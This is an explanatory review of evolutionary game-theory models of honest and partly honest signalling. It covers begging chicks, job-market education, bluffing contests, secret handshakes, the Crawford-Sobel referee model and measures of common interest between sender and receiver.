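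- A hybrid equilibrium exists if c is above zero but below b − k × d, and a parent that knew nothing about its chick would keep the food, which requires d to be greater than k × (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose that k is 0.5, a is 0.8, b is 0.4, d is 0.3 and 40% of chicks are needy. Being fed is worth 0.65 to a needy chick and 0.25 to a healthy one, after subtracting the harm to the parent. Begging is honest only if its cost is between those two figures. If it costs only 0.1, all the needy chicks and two-thirds of the healthy ones beg, and parents feed 40% of the chicks that beg (0.1 ÷ 0.25). Parents are slightly worse off than if no chick begged, because they share in their chicks' costs.

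Honest begging can also leave both parent and chick worse off than they would be without signals, because of the loss a chick must take for begging to stay honest. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann raised this objection in 1997, and Huttegger and Zollman describe it in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. This happens in the example when 60% of chicks are needy instead of 40%. Parents would then willingly feed every chick unasked, which gives a parent 1.20 and a chick 1.35, including the value each places on the other. Honest begging gives them about 1.17 and 1.10, even with the smallest loss that keeps it honest. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, which used learning agents in place of evolving animals, most agents learned to give the food without waiting for a signal when the game's parameters were within a certain range.

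### Education as a signal

The same problem arises in Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, studied a version in which able workers produce 2, less able workers produce 1, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount e of it costs an able worker e ÷ 2 and a less able worker e.

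If employers treat education as proof of ability, it raises a worker's pay by 1. Education costs less able workers e and able workers half as much, so only able workers buy it when e is between 1 and 2. If e is below 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which all able workers and some of the less able get educated, and a share e of employers pay educated workers more. That share again falls toward zero as e does, and employers judge workers no more accurately on average than if they ignored education.

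Economists have often disregarded such equilibria because their rules for selecting a reasonable equilibrium tend to exclude them. Wagner replies that a job market in which only the most able workers invested heavily in education would not look like any real one.

### Which equilibrium would evolution reach?

Even if honest signalling is stable, a population may never reach it. Bergstrom made this point to Quanta Magazine (2013) about honest signals with high costs. To study this, researchers start a model from many random mixtures of strategies and count how many lead to each outcome. The set of starting mixtures that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

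In 2010, Huttegger and Zollman studied how signalling evolves in the Sir Philip Sidney game. Silence was more likely to evolve than honest signalling when parent and chick had conflicting interests. In some cases, fewer than 20% of starting points led to honest signalling.

Those results covered only a few settings of the game. Kane and Zollman randomly generated 1,000 games in which honest signalling was an equilibrium, and simulated each from 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations led to honest signalling. Populations reached it most often when the signal's cost was close to the minimum that deters liars.

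They then generated another 1,000 games with costs too low for complete honesty, and ran them for 50,000 generations because evolution is slow near a hybrid equilibrium. Partial honesty evolved considerably more often than complete honesty had. It was most common when the cost was low but not close to zero.

That comparison was between two groups of games, so Kane and Zollman also tried 1,000 games in which chicks had both an easy and a demanding way to beg. Chicks could signal honestly using the demanding one or partly honestly using the easy one. In the vast majority of these games, more starting populations led to partial honesty than to honest signalling.

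Wagner found much the same in the Spence game, running 1,000 random starting points for each cost. At every cost tested, more starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium or to cycles around it than led to complete honesty in the games where complete honesty was possible. Partial honesty was also more common when both outcomes were possible in the same game, even though the expensive signal cost only 2.5% more than the minimum needed to deter less able workers. Most starting points led either to partial communication or to none.

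In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) found hybrid equilibria in models of courtship as well as begging, and concluded that partial honesty is at least as plausible as costly honesty.

These results weaken the case for expecting honest handicaps everywhere, but the size of an outcome's basin of attraction doesn't measure how likely that outcome is to evolve in nature. A random starting population contains every strategy in large numbers, even one such as a chick begging only when it is healthy. Real populations probably start with a much narrower range of behaviour.

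Partial honesty fits the observation, noted by Huttegger and colleagues, that field studies and experiments generally find signal costs too low to keep animals completely honest. Supporters of the handicap principle also had reason to expect some lying, because Johnstone and Grafen (1993) concluded in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that signalling would almost never be perfectly honest.

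### Do the cycles settle down?

The perfectly repeating cycles appear in the replicator dynamics of all three games, but they are fragile. Wagner shows that if a few players at a time in the Spence game switch directly to their best response, the population instead spirals inward and settles at the hybrid equilibrium.

A low, steady rate of mutation has a similar effect. Huttegger and colleagues report a proof that, if mutation is rare enough, populations near the hybrid equilibrium converge to a point close to it. Mutation adds more of a rare strategy than it removes, so it counteracts every swing. For example, when nearly all weak applicants lie, most mutations among them produce honest ones.

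Both results assume infinite populations, in which chance plays no part. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual senders and receivers for a million generations. Populations moved towards the hybrid equilibrium where one existed, but they kept swinging around it irregularly and often drastically. The size of the swings depended on the frequency and size of mutations. Faster evolution on one side could dampen the swings on the other.

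A biologist who visits such a population once might therefore find mostly honest signals or mostly false ones, but neither would show that the population was about to settle there. The biologist could also mistake partial honesty for an honest system with some random errors. Kane and Zollman report that Bergstrom and colleagues suggested looking for variation among both senders and receivers, since a hybrid equilibrium requires some receivers to ignore a signal that others act on. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory test by Rubin and colleagues in which communication between people was partly informative.

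### Bluffing in contests

Honest and dishonest senders can also coexist when signals are free, if receivers make lying dangerous. In Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, two animals compete for a prize they can't divide. Each is weak or strong and knows only its own strength. Each signals either "strong" or "weak", then attacks, flees, or waits to see whether the other flees. An honest weak animal gives way to an opponent that signals "strong". A bluffer, which is a weak animal that signals "strong", risks an attack if its opponent really is strong.

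In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) attributes the mix of honest animals and bluffers to a reward for bluffing that depends on how many others bluff. In one set of values from the study, the prize is worth 22 and each animal loses 12 in a fight between two weak animals. When two honest weak animals meet, they fight and each has an even chance of the prize, so each averages 11 − 12 = −1. A bluffer scares an honest weak opponent away and gets 22, which is 23 more than it would average by being honest. Bluffing leaves a weak animal 1 worse off than honesty against another bluffer and 21 worse off against a strong opponent. If half of the animals are strong, these gains and losses balance when about 8% of weak animals bluff.

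Unlike the employers in the applicant game, receivers here do clearly better by responding to the signal than by ignoring it. About 92% of the animals that display strength would be strong, so a weak animal that backs off usually avoids a harmful defeat. Lying stays rare because strong opponents punish it.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such mixtures would evolve. Helgesen and colleagues reported in 2013 that bluffers and honest animals did not coexist in their simulations, and criticised earlier models by Számadó and a colleague for allowing only eight strategies. Számadó's 2017 study allowed 36 and compared both research groups' payoffs, starting populations and parameter ranges. It included ten runs for each of 3,000 combinations of the earlier models' parameters.

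The starting population and the parameter range affected the results most. When populations started from a random mixture of all 36 strategies, signalling usually did not evolve. When they started from the original eight strategies, honest signalling was among the most frequent outcomes under either group's payoffs, and bluffing also evolved more often. In the parameter range that the critics had used, silence dominated no matter what else Számadó changed.

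The study shows that mixtures of honest animals and bluffers can evolve, but not how often they would, because Számadó chose the 3,000 combinations from regions where signalling had evolved in the earlier work. Számadó argues that starting with a random mixture is unrealistic because signals develop from behaviour that is already informative, such as the first movements of an attack. That is plausible, but it means the model is better at explaining how communication continues than how it begins.

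One possible example is the soft song of song sparrows, which is easy to produce and reliably predicts an attack. Some less aggressive birds give more threat displays than their behaviour warrants, and some aggressive birds give fewer. Számadó suggests that the success of each type may depend on how common the others are.

### Costs or trade-offs?

In contests such as Enquist's, the display itself has no cost for honest animals, which raises a wider question about the handicap principle. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that the stability of honesty depends on how a sender's gains and losses would change if it sent a different signal, not on what the honest signal costs. In their general model, the conditions for honesty restrict those changes but not the cost of the honest signal. That cost can be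 zero, or even negative if sending the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does.

In the applicant game, suppose strong applicants already have a good portfolio, so showing it costs them nothing, while faking one would cost a weak applicant 0.3. Lying then earns at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, less than the 0.8 from silence, so everyone can be honest at no cost. If faking a portfolio costs only 0.1, the hybrid equilibrium returns, with two-thirds of weak applicants lying and half of employers responding. The c in the formula c ÷ 0.2 is therefore the liar's cost. The cost to strong applicants affects only how much they gain, unless it is high enough to stop them from making the claim.

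Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest Signalling Made Simple*, describe it as the idea that signal costs deter dishonesty, and note several criticisms of its models. Much of the dispute depends on whose costs the principle refers to. The portfolio example refutes the principle if it means that honest senders must bear a high cost, but supports it if it means that lying must cost more than it gains. The second version is harder to test in the field, because biologists would need to measure the cost of a false signal, and no animal sends one in a fully honest population.

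## Can communication restart after it has collapsed?

Once no employer trusts the claim "I am strong", replicator dynamics can't bring trust back. A strategy's growth is proportional to its current share, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, however well it would do. Recovery needs a source of new behaviour, such as genetic mutation, copying errors, or people who try something different.

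A single change rarely restarts communication, because neither senders nor receivers gain by changing alone. One side's new behaviour has to last until the other side changes too.

### Experimentation

The simplest case is a game in which sender and receiver want the same thing. There are two states, and the more common one has probability p. Both players earn 1 if the receiver's act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Receivers who ignore signals and always choose the act for the more common state earn p on average, and those who act on random signals earn 0.5.

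Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, added experimentation to replicator dynamics. If x is the share of senders who use a strategy, then

dx/dt = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff) + ε × (1 − 4x)

Senders have four strategies. Two are honest codes, and two always send the same signal. The last term pulls each strategy's share towards a quarter. Receivers follow the same equation with their own rate of experimentation, δ.

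When both rates are small, the outcome depends on their ratio. The state without communication is unstable, and nearly all populations reach almost perfect signalling, if

δ ÷ ε > 2 × (2p − 1)² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Probability of the common state | Ratio δ ÷ ε that receivers must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 |

If both sides experiment equally often, communication restarts as long as p is below about 0.79. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, it restarts at any p. When receivers experiment too rarely relative to senders for communication to restart, populations close to the state without communication move towards it. Signalling is also stable under these conditions, so the outcome depends on where a population starts.

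A simplified version of the game shows why receivers' experiments matter. Half of the senders use one honest code and half use its reverse. Each sender is perfectly reliable, but receivers who don't know which code a sender uses learn nothing from the signal, so nearly all of them ignore it. Experimentation keeps adding a few receivers who follow one code or the other, but selection removes them because they earn 0.5, while receivers who ignore the signals earn p. The share following each code settles at about δ ÷ (p − 0.5), which is 0.25% when p is 0.9 and δ is 0.001.

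If slightly more than half of the senders happen to use the first code, receivers who understand that code do a little better than those who understand the other, so they become more common. Senders who use the first code are then understood more often, and it spreads further. This feedback is stronger when there are more listeners. Experimentation by senders counteracts it by moving the two codes back towards equal shares. In the simplified game, the first code's lead grows if δ ÷ ε is above (2p − 1)².

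Rare events can still support communication if they matter enough. Hofbauer and Huttegger treat p as a weight that reflects both how often a state occurs and how much a correct response to it is worth. If a predator is present 10% of the time, but responding correctly to its presence is worth nine times as much as responding correctly to its absence, the two states have equal weight.

Communication also restarts more easily if individuals tend to meet others like themselves. Skyrms considers a population in which everyone sometimes sends and sometimes receives, and the common state has probability 0.8. Individuals who ignore signals get an average payoff of 0.8. The first few to use an honest code average 0.65 with everyone else and 1 with each other, so they do better than those who ignore signals only if more than about 43% of their encounters are with each other. Living near relatives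 could make such encounters more frequent.

Experimentation does much less to restart communication in the applicant game. Suppose we add the same kind of term, at a rate of 0.001, to the equations for the share of weak applicants who lie and the share of employers who trust. After a collapse, lying brings almost no advantage, so experimentation slowly makes liars less common. Trusting the claim then becomes less harmful to employers, and more of them trust it. But as soon as some employers trust the claim, lying becomes worthwhile again. The population settles with about 74% of weak applicants lying and 2% of employers trusting the claim. Lowering the rate of experimentation reduces the share who trust roughly in proportion.

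### Which side should adapt faster?

How fast each side adapts also matters. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and robustness in the David Lewis signaling game*, ran the common-interest game from random starting mixtures, without mutation, and slowed one side to a half or a tenth of its normal speed. Populations reached signalling more often when senders adapted faster than receivers, and less often when receivers were faster.

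Receivers that adapt quickly stop listening too early. If few senders in the starting mixture use an honest code, these receivers soon switch to always choosing the act that suits the common state, and senders then have no reason to be informative. If receivers adapt slowly, senders have time to adopt whichever code the existing listeners understand best, and receivers then do better by listening.

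This may seem to conflict with the finding that receivers should experiment more, since Hofbauer and Huttegger explain the threshold by saying that receivers must be responsive enough to senders' experiments. Brusse and Bruner suggest that frequent mutation in effect slows a population's evolution, which would make the two results agree. The simplified game supports this suggestion. The number of listeners depends on how fast experimentation creates them relative to how fast selection removes them, so slower selection among receivers has the same effect as a higher δ.

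The same reasoning counts against Hofbauer and Huttegger's example in which communication fails because the receivers' species has much longer generations. If longer generations slowed mutation and selection among receivers by the same factor, the threshold would not change.

But slow receivers can't restart communication on their own. Senders need listeners to adapt to, and a collapsed population has few or none, unlike a random starting mixture, which has many. Slow adaptation is also risky when interests conflict. In the applicant game, more weak applicants end up lying when employers are slow to adapt.

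Brusse and Bruner also gave receivers a third act with the same payoff in either state. They call it a hedgehog strategy, after the animal that rolls into a ball whatever the threat. In their example, a forager who can't see the prey can follow a partner's call to the left or right, or leave the hunt and gather something less valuable. When the two states are equally likely, this option starts to draw populations away from signalling once its payoff exceeds 0.5, the expected payoff from guessing.

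Unequal state probabilities can then make signalling more likely. If the safe act has a payoff of 0.8, signalling is most common when one state has a probability of 0.8. The safe act and the act for the common state then have the same expected payoff. Brusse and Bruner suggest that competition between these acts slows the spread of both, which gives honest senders time to become common.

### When listening has a cost

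In the models so far, receivers lose nothing by attending to signals. If all senders stay silent, a receiver who would respond to a signal does as well as one who wouldn't, so responsive receivers can become more common by chance. But an employer who has to spend an hour reading each application has a reason to stop reading them.

Skyrms gives an example in which senders and receivers have common interests and the two states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Sending a signal reduces a sender's payoff by 0.3, staying silent doesn't reduce it, and listening reduces a receiver's payoff by 0.1. Suppose all senders stay silent and all receivers choose the act for the more likely state. A receiver who starts listening loses 0.1, and a sender who starts signalling in the less likely state loses 0.1 on average. Because any change by one side alone lowers that side's payoff, populations near this one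 move toward it.

To restart communication, many senders and many receivers would have to change their behaviour. If senders choose between silence and signalling the rarer state, signalling benefits a sender only when more than 30% of receivers listen, and listening benefits a receiver only when more than 30% of senders signal. Occasional experiments won't reach either threshold, even though both sides would be better off communicating.

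Communication can restart more easily if the cost of a signal depends on the state. Skyrms supposes that each of two signals is free in one state and costs 0.3 in the other. Even when nobody is listening, senders do better by choosing the free signal, and their choice reveals the state. A receiver who pays 0.1 to listen then earns 0.9, compared with 0.67 for one who doesn't. Silence on both sides is no longer an equilibrium, so communication can restart without a lucky coincidence. But it may settle on the wrong code, in which senders always pay 0.3 because receivers have come to expect the costly signal.

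### Luck in small populations

Replicator dynamics leaves out chance, but in a small population a strategy that earns less than average can take over by luck. The standard model of this is the Moran process. In each round, every individual plays the game with every other, and those with higher payoffs have higher fitness. Then a randomly chosen individual dies and a newborn replaces it. The newborn copies the strategy of a member of the population, and fitter members are more likely to be copied.

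Without mutation, all strategies but one eventually die out. If mutation is very rare, each mutant either disappears or takes over before the next one arrives, so the population is uniform almost all the time. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N.

Huttegger and colleagues describe a version of the applicant game in which signals are free and each individual is sometimes an applicant and sometimes an employer. A small population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in Nash equilibria, where signals carry no information. It spends the remaining 24% in other uniform states, such as one in which everybody lies and is believed.

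Perfect signalling isn't an equilibrium in this game, but it is common because populations enter it more easily than they leave it. Moving from pooling to honesty raises applicants' average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and employers' from 0.6 to 1. Moving from honesty to successful lying raises applicants' payoff only from 0.88 to 1. Once there are enough honest mutants to meet each other, they therefore have a larger advantage over a pooling population than lying mutants have over an honest one.

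The first honest mutant still has to survive, and it would lower its payoff by trusting the words "I am strong" while everyone says them. But signals in this model have no built-in meaning, so a mutant can use silence as the sign of strength. As an applicant, it stays silent only when strong, and as an employer, it hires only applicants who stay silent. It earns exactly what everyone else earns when it interacts with them, and more when it interacts with its own kind.

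The standard formula for the Moran process gives the chance that each mutant takes over. The table compares two strategies at a time and sets fitness equal to payoff.

| Population size | Honest mutant takes over a pooling population | Lying mutant takes over an honest population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.1% |

A liar benefits from its first encounter whatever the population size, but an honest mutant benefits only from meeting others of its kind. A few honest mutants are much less likely to meet among 1,000 individuals than among 10, so in a larger population they have to become more common by chance before selection favours them. This fits the finding that larger populations spend less of their time signalling. In the limit of an infinite population, the Moran process behaves like a version of replicator dynamics, and communication doesn't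 return.

Huttegger and colleagues report that small populations favour signalling across a wide range of state probabilities and strengths of selection. The result depends on mutation being very rare and on individuals acting as both sender and receiver. It describes the share of time a population spends signalling rather than a lasting recovery, because liars repeatedly destroy communication and honest mutants repeatedly rebuild it with a signal that the liars aren't using.

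### Secret handshakes

The economist Arthur Robson described the general form of this trick in 1990, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, and called it a secret handshake. A mutant sends a free signal that nobody else sends. It cooperates with others that send the same signal, and otherwise behaves as everyone else does.

The handshake can last if mimics gain nothing by failing to cooperate after giving it. In a stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, use a version in which each hunter gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 3. Handshakers get 1 with the rest of the population and 5 with each other, so they spread. A mimic who gives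 the handshake but hunts hare gets 3 from them, less than the 5 it would get by cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a mimic gains. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Handshakers can still invade a population of defectors, but mimics then give the handshake, defect, and earn more than the handshakers they exploit. Once everybody gives the handshake and defects, it no longer carries any information about who will cooperate. Robson therefore concluded that players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome temporarily, but not permanently.

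After an old handshake collapses, mutants can establish a new one if a signal remains unused. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, summarise two ways this can fail. The existing population may already use every available signal, or it may respond to the new one in a way that harms the mutants.

Communication is therefore easier to restart when everyone sends the same signal than when people use all their signals at random, although neither pattern conveys information. Skyrms finds the same in the common-interest game with unequal states. If all senders use one signal, a few mutants with the right code can start communication by using the other. But if some senders always send the first signal and others always send the second, these senders mislead new listeners, and pooling can persist.

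Having more signals should therefore help. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, studied small populations whose members exchange free signals before they play and tend to imitate those who do better. They found that more signals benefit cooperators, who learn to tell signals apart and avoid being cheated. According to Huttegger and colleagues, a small population with many signals may spend most of its time cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

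Part of the reason is that a mimic has to send the one signal that cooperators already use, while a new group of cooperators can use any signal that the defectors don't send. Suppose that mutants pick one of n signals at random, and decide at random whether to cooperate with each signal they might see. A mutant in a population of handshakers is a mimic with probability 1/(2n). A mutant in a population of defectors who all send one signal starts a new handshake with probability (n − 1)/(4n). New handshakes are half as likely as mimics when there are two signals, but 4.5 times as likely when there are ten. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of having many signals, because cooperators can also drift into trusting a signal that nobody sends, and a defector can then exploit them by sending it.

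Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) proved in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutation becomes extremely rare, even when the handshake lowers the payoff of the mutants who use it.

Abolhasani and colleagues simulated the turnover of signals in a larger population. Their 1,800 agents had 100 signals, each of which reduced the sender's payoff by a fixed amount between 0 and 0.5. Agents inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for responding to each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signal spread while others responded to it with cooperation. This attracted exploiters, and newer signals then replaced the old one. Cooperation survived, but agents defected more often than they cooperated, and in the most common kind of encounter one agent exploited the other. In the stag hunt,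 nearly everyone cooperated and the population settled on a few signals that reduced the sender's payoff only slightly.

The most common signals had the highest payoff after subtracting their cost, so a costly signal could spread if enough agents rewarded it. Agents also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, and successful signals lasted longer, when agents played only with their four nearest neighbours on a grid.

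Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to explain the results with equations that track only population averages. These accounted for cooperation in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. To explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to include the fact that the few agents who send a new signal tend to be related, and so to have inherited the same response to it. A new signal can thus identify cooperators until exploiters start sending it too.

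## How much conflict of interest can communication survive?

In the applicant game, even a tiny conflict of interest rules out communication. If weak applicants got 0.99 instead of 0.8 when declined, they would still gain by lying whenever any employer trusted the claim, so employers would still stop trusting it. A weak applicant can't overdo the lie, because getting hired is always the best outcome. But many senders want to exaggerate only a little, and a lie that goes too far hurts them as well as the receiver.

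### A referee who exaggerates

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out what such senders can communicate with free signals. Suppose a referee knows an applicant's ability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An employer reads the reference and decides how demanding a job to offer, on the same scale. The employer wants the job to match the applicant's ability, but the referee wants a job that is harder by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the job offered and the job it wants.

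Employers can't rely on precise references, however small the referee's bias. If b is 0.05 and the employer believes the referee's numbers, the referee will add 0.05 to each. If the employer then subtracts 0.05, the referee will add 0.10, and every further correction leads to more exaggeration.

Vague references can be informative even when the referee wants to exaggerate. Suppose the referee says only "fair", "good" or "excellent", each word covers a range of abilities, and the employer offers a job suited to the midpoint of that range. The referee can then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may put the candidate in a job that is much too hard.

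To find the ranges, consider an applicant exactly on the boundary between a range of length L and the next one up, of length L′. The lower word leads to a job L/2 below the applicant's ability, which is L/2 + b below what the referee wants. The higher word leads to a job L′/2 above the applicant's ability, which is L′/2 − b above what the referee wants. The referee must find these equally bad, since otherwise the better word would also be better for applicants just across the boundary. Setting the two distances equal gives

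L′ = L + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, then

N × L + 2b × N × (N − 1) = 1

The length of the lowest range, L, is positive only if 2b × N × (N − 1) is less than 1. When b is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three words can have distinct meanings. With three ranges, the boundaries are at 0.13 and 0.47, and the employer offers jobs at 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. If an applicant's ability is 0.10, the referee wants a job at 0.15 for them. "Fair" leads to a job at 0.07 and "good" to one at 0.30. The referee honestly says "fair" because 0.07 is closer to 0.15.

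The next table applies the same formula to other biases. The typical error is the square root of the employer's average squared error.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Information (bits) | Employer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 2.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
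| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 | 0.29 |

As bias (b) increases, references gradually become less precise, and from b = 1/4 only babbling is possible, meaning that references carry no information. The highest praise is always the least precise, and with a bias of 0.05, "excellent" covers more than half of all applicants.

The referee's bias doesn't raise the average job offer, because the employer knows which abilities each word covers. The referee's average loss is always b² more than the employer's. If referees could commit to reporting exact abilities, the employer's loss would fall to zero and theirs to b², so both sides would gain, but referees can't make that commitment when they can send any message without penalty.

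Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but showed that the theorem is correct. Experimenters have tested the model's predictions on people.

### Do populations find the most informative equilibrium?

Equilibria with fewer messages always exist alongside the most informative one. When b is 0.05, the referee and employer could also use two words with a boundary at 0.40, or they could babble. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the most informative equilibrium because it stands out and both sides do better in it on average.

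In *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, Veller and Hayward (2018) tested this argument with a simpler version of the game. The state is 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and the receiver can choose 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The sender again wants an act b above the state. The model has 100 senders and 100 receivers, with very rare mutations, as in the Moran model described earlier.

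| What signals reveal | Bias at which this can be an equilibrium | Bias at which it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | up to 0.5 | below 0.4 |
| Only whether the state is 0 | up to 0.75 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Nothing | any | above 1 |

The results broadly support Crawford and Sobel, since populations usually had the most informative signals that the bias allowed. But when the bias was between 0.75 and 1, senders usually revealed whether the state was 0, even though they don't do this in any equilibrium.

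Unused signals are a likely explanation. While all senders use one signal, receivers respond to it with 1, and their response to any other signal can drift. If it drifts to 1.5, senders in states 1 and 2 gain by switching to that signal, which makes signals informative again. Receivers then learn that the old signal means state 0 and respond to it with 0. This is too low for senders in state 0, so they switch too, and all senders use one signal again. Communication can therefore keep collapsing and restarting even though signals are free and interests conflict.

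### Measuring common interest

A single number such as b can describe a conflict only if states and acts lie on a common scale. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) defines a measure, C, for games without such a scale. The sender and receiver each rank the acts in each state, and C is the share of pairs of acts that they rank in the same order, averaged over states according to their probabilities. With three acts, there are three pairs to compare. C is 1 when the rankings always match and 0 when they are always reversed.

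In the applicant game, employers agree with strong applicants and disagree with weak ones, so C is 0.4, the share of applicants who are strong. C would still be 0.4 if weak applicants got 0.99 when declined, because it depends on how often the two sides disagree, not on how much is at stake.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied games with free signals, three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. For each of the ten possible values of C in such games, they generated 1,500 games with random whole-number payoffs from 0 to 99. They then searched each game by computer for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state, which requires the sender's signals to be informative and the receiver to use that information.

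The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. At low values of C, only a small minority had one. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Even at C = 1, the share stayed below 100%. In about one-ninth of the games at C = 1, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for signals.

C predicts how common communication is across many games better than it predicts whether communication is possible in a particular game. Some games with a high C allowed very little communication, only 0.03 bits in one case. Communication also depends on how much each side's ranking of acts changes from state to state. If the receiver's ranking hardly changes, one act is good enough in every state and signals have little value. If the sender's ranking hardly changes but the receiver's does, communication is most common at intermediate values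 of C, where the two sides can reach a compromise.

### Communication between opponents

A few games had informative equilibria even at C = 0, where one side's best act is always the other's worst. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, with the sender's payoff again listed first.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
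| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In one equilibrium under these payoffs, the sender uses signal A in state 1, signal B in state 3, and each signal with probability 1/2 in state 2. The receiver responds to A with act 1. After B, the receiver chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3.

After signal A, the state is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. If the receiver knew the state was 1, it would prefer act 3, which pays 6, to act 1, which pays 5. But act 3 pays nothing in state 2, so it averages 4, while act 1 averages 4.67. The receiver therefore chooses act 1, so the signal's ambiguity protects the sender from exploitation in state 1.

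After signal B, the probabilities are 1/3 for state 2 and 2/3 for state 3. All three acts then give the receiver an average payoff of 2, so it can mix acts 2 and 3 without lowering its payoff. Given that mixture, the sender gets 5 from signal A and 4 from signal B in state 1, and 2 from either signal in states 2 and 3, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits about the state, out of a possible 1.58. But neither side benefits from this communication. The sender's average payoff is 3 and the receiver's is 3.33, the same as if the receiver ignored all signals and always chose act 1. The receiver could therefore stop listening without lowering its payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call this equilibrium very fragile, but add that some other informative equilibria at C = 0 are less fragile.

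The two sides arguably have more in common here than C suggests, because in state 1, act 1 is almost as good for each of them as its favourite act. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore tried a stricter measure, which also takes into account whether the two sides agree about which acts are better than average in each state. This game is not one of complete conflict by that measure, but they found others that are and still have informative equilibria. They make no such claim about constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other.

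### Taking turns to exploit each other

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) used replicator dynamics in *Common Interest and Signaling Games* to test whether populations would reach such equilibria. They again generated 1,500 games at each level of C and ran each from 1,000 random starting points, for 15 million simulations in total. They counted a run as communication if, at its end, the receivers' acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state.

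Communication again became steadily more common as C rose. Across the ten levels of C, the share of runs with communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in the earlier study. The two studies agree about the effect of C. But the correlation is between two lists of ten numbers that both rise steadily, so it doesn't show that a game's equilibria predict what its populations will do.

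The runs at C = 0 show how far the two can differ. About 2% of them ended with communication, by the researchers' count, but none was approaching an informative equilibrium. The lowest value of C at which any run did so was 0.22. Most of the communicating populations at C = 0 were instead going round in cycles, as in this game:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
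| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

Nearly all senders in this population use signal B in state 1, and all of them use signal A in state 3. Receivers always respond to B with act 3. What changes is the signal that senders use in state 2 and the way receivers respond to A:

1. When fewer senders use A in state 2, A becomes a better sign of state 3. More receivers respond to it with act 2, which pays them 62 in state 3 and leaves the sender with 15.
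2. Act 2 pays senders 99 in state 2, so more of them start using A there.
3. A is now a less reliable sign of state 3, and act 2 pays receivers only 1 in state 2. More of them respond with act 1, which pays them 95 there.
4. Act 1 pays senders nothing in state 2, so they return to B, which gets them 62.

Senders and receivers each exploit the other's latest behaviour, which they can do only if senders respond to the state and receivers respond to the signal. The swings in behaviour are small enough that the information stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Some of that information is always reliable, because no sender uses A in state 1 and receivers who see A can therefore rule that state out.

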